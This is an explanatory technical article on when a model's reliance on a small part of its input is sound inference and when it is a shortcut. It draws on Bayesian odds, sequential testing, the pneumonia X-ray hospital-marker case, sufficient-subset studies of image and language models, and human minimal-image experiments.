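# When relying on sparse evidence is legitimate inference rather than a shortcut

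## What a cue is and how much evidence a prediction needs

People and machine-learning models often reach a conclusion from a small part of the available information. A birdwatcher identifies a species from two notes of its song, and an image classifier labels a photograph from one patch of it. Sometimes that part is enough to determine the answer. At other times, relying on it works only while circumstances stay the same. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognize cows by the grass around them will fail on a cow on a beach. Developers need to distinguish these cases to decide which of a model's habits to leave alone and which to train away. Making that distinction draws on statistics, psychology and the theory of causation as much as on machine learning.

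### Cues, labels and shortcuts

A classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia", to an input, such as a photograph or a chest X-ray. Developers collect many inputs with their correct labels (the training data), and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's decision rule until its answers match those labels well. They then measure its accuracy on test data, which are inputs held back from training, usually a random sample of the same collection. A cue, or feature, is any property of an input that carries information about the label, such as the outline of an animal, the color of the background, or a word in a sentence. Evidence is sparse when a conclusion rests on a small part of the available input. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the classifier is later used on, as when one hospital uses a classifier trained on another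 hospital's scans.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut, a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. Its toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit both the training data and the ordinary test data: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere in the picture.

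Each of these rules uses a single property of the image, so sparsity cannot be what makes position a shortcut and shape a proper cue. The difference shows only when the network is tested on a different kind of image, and someone has to choose which kind. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If stars always appeared in the same corners for as long as anyone used the network, position would be a good cue. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified definition of a shortcut and proposes a comparative one. Under that definition, one feature is a shortcut with respect to another if the model wrongly relies on it, which becomes visible on inputs where the two features conflict.

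### Weighing cues by their odds

The number of cues behind a prediction is a poor measure of the evidence for it. The standard measure of a cue's strength is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the cue is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 5%, for instance, is the same as odds of 1 to 19. In this form the rule is

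posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are those before one sees the cue and the posterior odds those after. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, illustrates it with a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and the test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is 3, the odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, and a patient with a positive result has a 43% chance of being sick.

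One strong cue can raise a probability more than ten weak ones. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and a cue appears in half of the sick patients but only one in 200 of the healthy. Its likelihood ratio is 100, so it raises the odds from 1:19 to 100:19, or about 5.3 to 1, and the probability from 5% to 100/119, or about 84%. Ten weaker cues might have a ratio of 1.5 each. If they are independent among the sick and among the healthy, their ratios multiply to about 58, and the probability reaches 75%. If all ten describe the same observation, the combined ratio is still 1.5, and the probability rises only to about 7%.

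The presence of a cue can be much stronger evidence than its absence, or the reverse. In the example, half of the sick patients lack the strong cue, so its absence only roughly halves the odds of illness, and a patient without it still has about a 2.6% chance of being ill. Inferring illness from the cue's presence may therefore be sound even though its absence is very little evidence of health.

### How much evidence is enough

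*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) is the classic treatment of when to stop collecting evidence. Wald's test compares two hypotheses by taking observations one at a time and multiplying their likelihood ratios together. If the running product reaches an upper threshold, the investigator accepts one hypothesis. If it falls to a lower threshold, the investigator accepts the other. Otherwise, the investigator takes another observation.

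The thresholds depend on the error rates one will accept. If α is the acceptable rate of false alarms (accepting the hypothesis when it is false) and β is the acceptable rate of misses (rejecting it when it is true), the upper threshold is (1 − β)/α and the lower one is β/(1 − α). With both rates at 5%, the upper threshold is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the evidence has to favor the hypothesis by 19 to 1. A single cue with a ratio of 100 is enough to pass it. If each cue has a ratio of 3, the product rises to 3, then 9, then 27, so three cues are needed.

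Stopping after one observation is therefore not necessarily careless. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that this test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with the same error rates. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, explain that Wald's formulas are exact only if the product lands exactly on a threshold, and it usually goes past. With the formulas as given, either error rate can slightly exceed its target (reaching at most about 5.3% here), and the optimality proof no longer strictly applies. A cautious investigator can guarantee the false-alarm rate by using 1/α, or 20, as the upper threshold, which both examples still pass.

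The choice of α and β is a matter of cost, and Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) leaves it to the investigator to decide which risks are affordable. If misses stay at 5% and false alarms become more costly, the demands rise as follows:

| Acceptable rate of false alarms | Likelihood ratio required | Cues of ratio 100 needed | Cues of ratio 3 needed |
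|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| 1% | 95 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 2 | 7 |

The evidence needed also depends on the prior odds, which Wald's test does not use. A likelihood ratio of 19 gives odds of 19 to 1 only if the two hypotheses were equally probable at the start. For the disease that affects 5% of patients, the same ratio only brings the odds to even. Being 95% sure that a patient has the disease requires a ratio of 361, which is why the cue with a ratio of 100 raised the probability to only 84%.

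Often, though, a decision doesn't require 95% certainty. Suppose that treating a healthy patient does a tenth of the harm of leaving a sick one untreated. Treatment then does less expected harm than withholding it whenever the odds of disease exceed 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. A single cue with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the patient's probability of disease from 5% to about 14%, so it is right to treat on that cue even though the evidence is sparse and weak.

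### When the rest of the input adds nothing

Wald's argument for stopping early applies where further observations take time or money. A model that already has a whole image as its input saves little by ignoring most of it. The better reason to ignore the rest is that it adds nothing. The precise notion for this in probability theory is screening off, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced in 1956 in an account of common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* explains that an event C screens off the correlation between two other events if they are uncorrelated once one takes C into account.

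Write Y for the label, C for a cue and R for the rest of the input. The cue screens off the rest when

P(Y | C, R) = P(Y | C)

for all values of C and R that can occur together; in words, Y is independent of R given C. Anyone who knows the cue then gains nothing for this prediction by looking at the rest. If students pass an exam with 50 points or more, a student's score screens off hours of study, earlier grades and everything else that one might have used to guess whether the student passed.

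Whether a cue screens off other evidence is separate from how strong it is. Suppose one of two dice is slightly loaded. Knowing which die is on the table screens off the record of its earlier throws, but hardly changes the odds that the next throw will be a six. The medical cue with a ratio of 100 is strong, but it may not screen off other evidence. A second, independent cue with a ratio of 1/100 would bring the patient's probability back to 5%, and a doctor who stopped at the first cue would miss this change.

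Screening off also depends on the population, because it is a property of a probability distribution. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) use this dependence to define shortcut learning. They divide the input into a core part and a spurious part. The core part screens off the spurious part when the model is in use but not during training, so the spurious part improves predictions during training and the model comes to rely on it.

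Their experiment has the advantage that the correct answers provably stay the same when the inputs change. The models predict which of two optimization algorithms, programs that search for the lowest value of a function, will do better on a given problem. Both algorithms respond only to the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of the values unevenly, without changing their order, cannot affect which one wins. But it does change many of the statistics the prediction model uses. The model accounted for 85% of the variation in the outcome on the original test problems and 23% on the stretched ones. A second model, restricted to statistics that stretching doesn't change, accounted for 45% on both. The restriction therefore made the second model much less accurate on familiar problems than the model that used the shortcut.

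### Strong in one place, worthless in another

However strongly a cue is linked to the answer in one dataset, the link may not hold elsewhere. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that even a perfect correlation in a dataset can be spurious, meaning that a model should not rely on it.

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, distinguishes a cue's strength from its stability in a model small enough to solve on paper. Each input consists of two yes-or-no cues. The stable cue agrees with the label equally often everywhere, while the unstable cue agrees more often in some groups of data than in others. In Li's numerical example, the stable cue matches the label 77.5% of the time, and the unstable cue matches it 90% of the time in training. Their likelihood ratios are about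 3.4 and 9, respectively. A standard linear classifier trained on enough such data follows the unstable cue whenever the two disagree. In a new group where the unstable cue is right 85% of the time, the classifier is still more accurate than the stable cue. In a group where the unstable cue is right only 35% of the time, the classifier is wrong in 65% of cases, which is worse than chance. The trained rule is the same in both groups, and it does harm only where the unstable cue is less reliable than the stable one.

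In a well-known real case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*) trained image-recognition networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Each network's score was the chance that it ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, Indiana University's hospital network. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital, without using the images, scored 0.861 on the first test.

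So a network could gain a good deal by identifying where an X-ray came from, and this was easy. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heatmaps of the image regions that influenced its predictions highlighted, among other things, a metal token that technicians place near the corner of the image to mark left and right. The heatmaps do not show that the pneumonia network itself used the token, though people often retell the story that way. Most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so the token is best seen as the most visible of many marks of origin.

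Suppose such a token had a likelihood ratio of 100 in the training data and 5% of patients had pneumonia. A model that had learned this would give a patient with the token an 84% probability of pneumonia, which would be correct in the training hospitals. If the model were then used in a hospital where technicians put the same token on everyone, sick and healthy patients would show it equally often, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 1:19. The correct probability would be 5%, but the model would still give 84%. Nothing in the image would reveal the mistake, because the token would look the same in both hospitals.

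The actual ratio was smaller. By Zech and colleagues' counts, about 91% of the pneumonia X-rays in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the others, so coming from Mount Sinai was a cue with a ratio of about 4.5. To test how such a cue affects training, the researchers built artificial collections in which each hospital supplied half the patients and 5% of all patients had pneumonia. When the pneumonia rate was the same at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The wider gap is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain because the data from there contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

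### Four standards for calling a correlation spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but machine-learning researchers seldom use the term that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and recorded the criteria each used to call a correlation spurious. The most common was generalizability, meaning whether the correlation holds on new data (44% of papers), followed by relevance to the task (36%), harmfulness (28%) and human-likeness, meaning whether a person would use the cue (18%). Only 4% used a causal definition. A paper could be counted under more than one criterion.

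Bell and Wang give the X-ray token as an example to which all four questions apply, and the answers do not always agree. Whether the token generalizes depends on the new data. It remains informative on further X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH but is useless on those from Indiana. If a correlation had to hold in every conceivable population, all correlations would be spurious, so a claim about generalizability has to specify the data. Bell and Wang rightly complain that researchers rarely do this.

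Whether a cue is relevant depends on the task. The survey of shortcuts mentioned above gives the example of a classifier for land birds and water birds, where the background is spurious if the task is to sort birds by anatomy but relevant if it is to sort them by habitat. Similarly, the token seems irrelevant to diagnosing pneumonia, since pneumonia is in the lungs and the token lies outside them, but a hospital group forecasting how many pneumonia beds each site will need would have good reason to use the site.

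The token can fail the harmfulness test even where it passes generalization, the most popular of the four tests. If the two training hospitals shared one queue in which the X-rays with the highest scores were read first, a model that relies on the token would tend to place healthy Mount Sinai patients ahead of sick NIH patients. The sick NIH patients would wait longer than they would without the token, even though the overall ranking would be better. The token also fails the human-likeness test, because a radiologist would not diagnose pneumonia from a marker.

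Zech and colleagues describe other cues that might remain predictive across hospitals without helping anyone. Technicians use portable scanners for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so a network could learn that portable images more often show pneumonia. This may well be true in most hospitals, but the clinicians who ordered the scan already know how ill the patient is. Relying on chest tubes is more dangerous. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so the tubes appear in many of the X-rays labeled with that condition, and they are easier to detect than the collapse itself. In an emergency department, where patients arrive untreated, a network that relied on the tube could classify a collapsed lung as normal because there was no tube.

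## Measuring how little of an input a model needs

The researchers who studied pneumonia classifiers could test for one suspected cue because they knew which hospital each X-ray came from. When researchers have no particular cue in mind, they can delete parts of an input and measure how much they can remove before the model's answer changes. If the answer stays the same when very little of the input remains, the model can reach that answer from sparse evidence. Researchers need further tests to determine whether that evidence is good.

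### Finding a sufficient subset

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed a search that works on any model. Write f(x) for the model's confidence in its answer on an input x, and x_S for the same input with everything outside the subset S masked, that is, replaced by an uninformative value such as the average over the dataset. A sufficient input subset is a minimal S for which

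f(x_S) ≥ τ

where τ is a chosen threshold, such as 99%. A picture of 1,024 pixels has 2^1024 subsets, far too many to try, so the search works backward from the whole picture:

1. Mask each pixel in turn, one at a time, and record the model's confidence without it.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss hurts confidence least.
3. Repeat with the remaining pixels until none are left, keeping a record of the order.
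4. Starting from the blank picture, restore the pixels in reverse order, the last one removed coming first, until confidence reaches the threshold.

Working backward keeps cues that matter only in combination. Suppose an input has three features and the confidence threshold is 0.9. A and B together give a confidence of 0.95, with or without C. Either of them alone gives 0.5, and C gives 0.7 whether alone or with one of the others. The backward search drops C first, because removing it doesn't lower the confidence, and ends with A and B. A forward search, which starts from a blank input and adds whichever feature helps most, would begin with C and need all three to reach the threshold.

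The resulting subset is minimal only in the sense that masking any one more pixel would take confidence below the threshold. A smaller subset may exist that the search ruled out with an early removal. The input may also contain other sufficient subsets. To find them, Carter and colleagues mask the first subset and search the remainder for another, repeating this until what is left can't reach the threshold. In one beer review that a model rated positive for aroma, they found three separate groups of words, each sufficient by itself. So even when a small subset is sufficient, the model may have plenty of other evidence it could use.

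The search is slow, needing about half a million runs of the model for a picture of 1,024 pixels and about four billion for one of 299 by 299. For large images, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) replaces the one-by-one trials with a gradient, the rate at which confidence would change as each pixel fades toward its masked value. A single calculation gives this rate for every pixel. The faster search masks the 100 pixels whose removal should reduce confidence least, recalculates, and finishes after about 900 rounds. Its estimates are rough, so the subsets may be larger than necessary, but the last step still runs the model on the restored pixels, which guarantees that they are sufficient.

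### Five percent of the pixels

Carter and colleagues applied the original search to ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16, three networks that were standard at the time. All are convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and ship. ResNet18 needed on average 2.5% of an image, or about 26 pixels, to reach 99% confidence.

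In most experiments, the researchers kept the last 5% of pixels to survive the search and masked the rest. ResNet18 correctly classified 95.2% of full test images and 94.8% of these subsets, with slightly higher confidence on the subsets. On a random 5% of pixels its accuracy was 10%, which is chance. Four volunteers who classified 100 of the subsets averaged 19.2% accuracy, against roughly 94% for people on full images. Their accuracy rose to 40% when they saw 30% of the pixels, and to 68% when they saw half. The researchers say a model overinterprets when it is highly confident based on pixels in which people find nothing meaningful.

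Neural networks are often overconfident, so the pixels might have contained no real information about the class. To check, the researchers trained new ResNet18 networks on only the 5% subsets of the training images. These networks classified the subsets of the test images with 95.0% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, an Inception v3 network scored 77.2% on full images and, after retraining on subsets of 10% of the pixels, 71.4% on such subsets.

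The 94.8% is less surprising given how the search works. For each image, it tries about half a million masked versions and follows the ones that best preserve the network's original prediction. If it succeeds on nearly every image, the network's predictions on the subsets are nearly all the same as on the full images, so the two accuracies must be close. The figure shows that 51 pixels can almost always preserve the prediction, but not whether they do so because they carry evidence about the object.

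A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, classified the first one's pixel subsets with only 25.8% accuracy, and the two other architectures reached 29.2% and 27.5%. Carter and colleagues infer that the training images contain many different predictive patterns, any of which a network might learn. But the subsets would also fail on other networks if the search had exploited quirks in how the first network responds to masked images.

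### How the choice of pixels can give away the answer

The retraining experiment was meant to settle whether the pixels are informative, but the network that selects them has already processed the whole image. Its selection can therefore encode its prediction, which a network given only those pixels can then use.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines a method that trains two networks together, one to choose the important pixels and one to classify the image from those pixels alone. On handwritten digits, the pair reached 96% accuracy from a single pixel. Since no single pixel can distinguish ten digits, the first network had recognized the digit itself and signaled it through the pixel's position, for example using one location for a 3 and another for a 7. Jethani and colleagues also warn that training a new classifier on the selected pixels doesn't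 reveal this, because the new classifier can learn the same code.

The positions of selected pixels can reveal an image's class even when no network has been trained to signal it that way. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) studied attribution methods, which score each pixel by its importance to a prediction. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only maps of which pixels a method had marked as important, without their colors. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on full images in their set-up.

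They explain the effect with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the pattern of masked positions and X′ the masked image, then

I(X′; C) = I(X′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | X′)

The left side is all the information about the class that a retrained network could use. The first term on the right is what the pixel values add once the positions are known, and the second is what the positions alone reveal. The last term corrects for positions that can't be recovered from the masked image. When every masked pixel has the same fixed value, as in Carter and colleagues' experiments, the positions are easy to recover and the correction is close to zero. Using the retrained network's accuracy to measure the information in the pixels then also counts whatever their positions reveal.

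Carter and colleagues' own supplementary results suggest that their subsets leaked in this way. They also trained each architecture on subsets that another architecture had chosen:

| Images used for training and testing | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| 5% subsets chosen by ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 5% subsets chosen by ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
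| 5% subsets chosen by VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

When networks are trained on subsets of pixels, their accuracy depends on which network chose the pixels and hardly at all on which one learned from them. ResNet20 scored over two points higher on 5% of each image's pixels than on whole images when ResNet18 had chosen the pixels. Part of an image can't contain more information than the whole, so the improvement must come from the selection. The retrained networks may have learned to recover the selecting network's prediction, which would explain the results at least as well as Carter and colleagues' interpretation that the patterns are valid for any architecture. To keep the true label from leaking, Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the class that the network predicted rather than the true class. But ResNet18's predictions are right 95% of the time, so a leaked prediction is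 almost as useful as a leaked label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation computed for the predicted class can make that class look more probable than it is.

Random subsets avoid this problem because their pixel positions are chosen by chance. Networks trained on a random 5% of CIFAR-10 pixels scored about 51%, five times chance but far below 95%. On ImageNet, Inception v3 scored 64.5% after training on a random 10% of pixels, only seven points below its score on selected ones. The correct class was among its five best guesses slightly more often with random pixels (85.4%) than with selected ones (83.7%). So a random tenth of the pixels in a large photograph contains most of the information a network needs, because neighboring pixels are usually alike and the sample still covers every part of the scene. The random-subset results don't support the stronger claim that 5% of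 a tiny photograph contains nearly all of it.

### Masked images are unlike anything in training

The networks trained on full images could not have learned to infer the class from the positions of the remaining pixels, so leakage doesn't explain their results. However, they were classifying images that looked nothing like their training data. Masking is meant to remove information, but it also adds a pattern of a few dots on a uniform background that a network may respond to.

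*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured this response by blacking out square patches of ImageNet photographs. The predictions of ResNet-50, another convolutional network, shifted toward a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which resemble the pattern of black squares more than anything in the photographs. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. With a quarter of the image removed, the predictions had little to do with the image's content.

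Vision transformers offer a way around the problem, because they divide an image into patches and can process any subset of them. When Jain and colleagues left patches out, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction or gave a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast with ResNet-50. Painting the patches black instead removes the advantage. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a transformer correctly labels as a tumor. When they blacked out irrelevant regions, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. A simple linear adjustment to the model's output scores reduced the distortion, both in this case and in a language model answering medical questions, so much of the distortion must have been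 a consistent bias toward certain answers.

These distortions usually make a model fail on a masked image, so its success on a sufficient subset is slightly reassuring. But the search selects pixels for their effect on the model's output. If a few dots on a uniform background happen to raise the network's confidence in "ship", the search will tend to keep them.

Choosing the masks at random and training on them can avoid both problems. Jethani and colleagues propose judging any selection of pixels with a network trained on randomly masked images, which is used to gaps but can't have learned to read the label from the mask. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, apply the same principle to single patches. They gave ResNet-50 extra training in which half of the images had one random patch deleted. Its accuracy with the most damaging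 patch missing rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, while its accuracy on full images hardly changed. Part of the apparent dependence on one patch was therefore avoidable, either because the gap itself had misled the network or because the extra training taught it to make better use of the other patches. Carter and colleagues did not test their subsets this way in their own paper, and it would be the natural test to run.

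### From unreadable pixels to a defective model

Even if the subsets carry real information about the class, a model that uses them is not necessarily defective. Carter and colleagues call overinterpretation a pathology, yet they also describe the pixels as "valid statistical patterns of the benchmark". Both descriptions can be right only if the pathology concerns something beyond the benchmark, such as how the model behaves on other images.

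The volunteers' scores can't settle that, because the volunteers had no practice with masked images and no examples to learn from. Their 19.2% measures how well ordinary visual experience prepares people for scattered dots, not how much of an ordinary picture they need. Of the four standards for calling a correlation spurious, the pixels fail on human-likeness, and the other three remain open.

Some of the subsets that people can interpret are more worrying. Inception v3 needed on average 9% of an ImageNet photograph to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels were often near the border. For a pizza they were mainly on the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. A network that mistakes a round plate for a pizza will make errors on ordinary kitchen photographs. Testing whether Inception v3 does this would require showing it plates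 without pizza.

A sufficient subset can't replace that test, because its location depends partly on the search. When Carter and colleagues ran the faster search on CIFAR-10, it found pixels near the edges, though the original search on the same kind of network had not. On ImageNet, the faster search often began by removing the pixels that most influenced the prediction. The plate may be enough for the model to predict "pizza" once the pizza is hidden, yet contribute little when the pizza is visible. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) also requires that removing the pixels from the original image change the classification. Sets that meet both requirements are generally larger.

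Carter and colleagues' best evidence of harm is that, at every confidence threshold, the subsets for misclassified images were smaller than those for correctly classified ones. One would expect the reverse, since the networks were less confident on the images they got wrong and should have needed more pixels to reach each threshold. The result suggests that errors often come from relying on a few misleading pixels.

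That pattern has not held up in general, so the size of the subset is not a dependable warning of error. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared 15 image classifiers on ImageNet and found that misclassified images had larger subsets, by 2.6% on average. The conflict may arise because Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, whereas Kelly and colleagues required only that the original class remain the most probable. Under the second criterion, an image on which two classes are nearly tied can lose its top class after a small deletion.

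### Two attempts at a remedy

Carter and colleagues tried two ways of making networks rely on more of the image, and both enlarged the subsets. The first was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks scored 96.1% on CIFAR-10, about a percentage point more than a single network. The second was input dropout, which sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero in both training and testing. The researchers also tested the networks on CIFAR-10 images with added damage such as noise and blur, and on new photographs gathered in much the same way as the originals.

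| ResNet18 | Original test images | Damaged images | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.2% | 75.1% | 88.9% |
| Ensemble of five | 96.1% | 77.0% | 90.3% |
| Single network with input dropout | 94.2% | 80.4% | 86.3% |

Dropout lowered accuracy by one point on the original test images and raised it by about five on damaged ones. The researchers take this as a sign that dropout disrupts spurious patterns. Results in the supplement complicate that explanation, because dropout lowered accuracy on the new photographs by 2.6 points. A network trained on images with missing pixels should handle noise better whatever cues it uses, and this may account for most of the gain on damaged images.

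The ensemble's larger subsets also have a simpler explanation than better cues. A subset that is enough for one network to classify an image is rarely enough for another, so a subset that is enough for the average of five must include pixels that work for several of them. It would be larger even if each network still used the same patterns as before. Both remedies enlarged the subsets, but only one improved accuracy on new photographs, so a developer who aimed only for larger subsets could easily make a model worse.

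### Newer image and language models

Small sufficient subsets have persisted in newer image classifiers and are smallest in some of the largest ones. Kelly and colleagues used a tool called ReX, which masks large blocks of an image in different combinations, subdivides the blocks that preserve the classification, and ranks pixels by how much they contribute. It then restores pixels in that order until the original class returns. Five of the 15 models show the range:

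| Model | Average share of the image needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 Huge (version 1) | 5.0% | 89.0% |
| EVA Giant | 5.4% | 89.4% |
| ViT Large | 9.9% | 90.0% |
| ResNet152-D | 13.4% | 82.8% |
| Inception V3 | 23.9% | 80.0% |

The models also used different pixels. The best models of each family had pairwise overlap scores between 0.14 and 0.30, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical sets.

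Kelly and colleagues suggest that the very small sets may indicate overfitting, meaning that a model has learned peculiarities of its training images. But overfitting normally lowers accuracy on new images from the same source, and the models with the smallest sets were among the most accurate. They also suggest, more convincingly, that a model can have a small set only if it handles heavily masked images well, and the older Inception models handle them badly. High accuracy on ImageNet doesn't rule out shortcuts, but the sets look less strange than Carter and colleagues' did. Earlier work with ReX, cited by Kelly and colleagues, reported that such sets nearly always overlap the object as people outline it.

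Both studies tested Inception V3. Carter and colleagues found that 9% of the image was enough for 90% confidence, whereas Kelly and colleagues needed 24% just to keep the top predicted class the same. The studies used different images, and Carter and colleagues included only images that the network had classified confidently. Even so, a gap this wide means that a figure such as "5% of the image" depends on the search method as well as the model.

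The evidence for language models is more mixed. Some of the tests are cleaner because deleting words can leave ordinary text behind. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025), for example, measures the shortest stretch of recent text from which a model correctly and confidently predicts the next word or word fragment. It cuts text only from the beginning, so what remains reads normally.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) deletes material from the worked examples in a prompt as long as the model still produces the correct logical statements. The deletions removed about 73% of the notes on how one step related to the next, but only 43% of the labels identifying each step and 46% of the constraint text. Here the remaining text makes sense to a human reader because it is the example's basic logical structure.

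Other deletions that look harmless can make a model much less accurate. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that removing punctuation and common words such as "the" lowers accuracy, especially when a model has to find facts scattered through a long text. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a model answered one question correctly every time until the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong. A person would not need the deleted word to solve the problem. Nearly identical questions depended on quite different words, and some deletions even improved the answers. This instability is better evidence that a model is using a superficial rule than its ability to answer from a small part of the input would be, because the answer changes when the problem has not.

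## How much evidence people need

Researchers often treat people as the standard for how much evidence is enough. Carter and colleagues described small sets of pixels as meaningless because volunteers could classify only 19% of them, and 18% of the papers in Bell and Wang's survey called a correlation spurious because a person wouldn't use it. But people also draw conclusions from very little evidence, sometimes without justification. We need to know why sparse evidence is sometimes enough for people before we can use them as a standard for models.

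### The smallest pictures people recognize

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest parts of a picture that people can still name. They started with patches from ten grayscale images, each showing a different kind of object. Every patch had five descendants, either slightly smaller crops or the same patch at a lower resolution. If at least half of the viewers recognized a patch, the researchers showed its descendants to other viewers. They called a patch minimal if people recognized it but none of its five descendants reached 50%. About 14,000 people took part online and viewed 3,553 patches in total. Each person saw only one patch from each image, so nobody could use a larger crop to make sense of a smaller one.

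Recognition fell sharply when a minimal image lost a little more. The largest drop from a minimal image to one of its descendants averaged 57 percentage points. The method accounts for some of this, because a minimal image must reach the threshold while its descendants must miss it, and because the figure uses the largest of five differences. But a fall from 51% to 49% would also have met the definition. Ullman and colleagues infer that the small cut removes a feature on which recognition depends. Losing the same feature from a picture of the whole object does little harm because the rest of the picture makes up for it.

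Ullman and colleagues then gave the patches to five computer-vision models, including a deep convolutional network and HMAX, a model based on the primate visual system. Recognition dropped by an average of 0.71 for people in this comparison, but by only 0.14 for the models. The models were also worse at recognizing the minimal images. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked and that are "critical for recognition".

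That conclusion went too far, because the search looked for patches at the limit of what people can recognize, and there is no reason for a network's limit to be in the same place. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes the missing test, which ran the same kind of search on a network called BagNet-33. The network's probability for the correct class fell by 0.99 on average between the smallest crop it could classify and the best of that crop's descendants. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum also found sharp drops in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020), where they defined minimal patches by what an algorithm could recognize.

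The network's drop of 0.99 does not show that it is more sensitive than people, because the two figures measure different things. The human figure is the share of many viewers who gave the right answer. Viewers fail at different points, so that share falls more gradually. The network's figure is one system's confidence, which can fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as soon as its answer changes. The experiment still shows that abrupt failure at the limit is not unique to human vision.

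A more telling difference is that networks can fail abruptly even when given most of a photograph. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, had three networks classify every possible square crop of a given size from 500 ImageNet photographs, and looked for crops where a tiny adjustment changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. Even when the crops covered most of the photograph, trimming two pixels from the sides could change whether ResNet was right for almost one crop in 50. People recognize the two versions about equally well, and their accuracy drops sharply only when very little of the object is visible.

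### Newer networks and the role of experience

Later studies repeated the original comparison with video, again using clips that people selected. In *What can human minimal videos tell us about dynamic recognition models?* (2021), human recognition of rowing fell by 0.63 when the clips lost a little more of the picture and by 0.68 when they lost a little more of the movement. A network that identified rowing very well in ordinary videos showed much smaller drops on the same clips.

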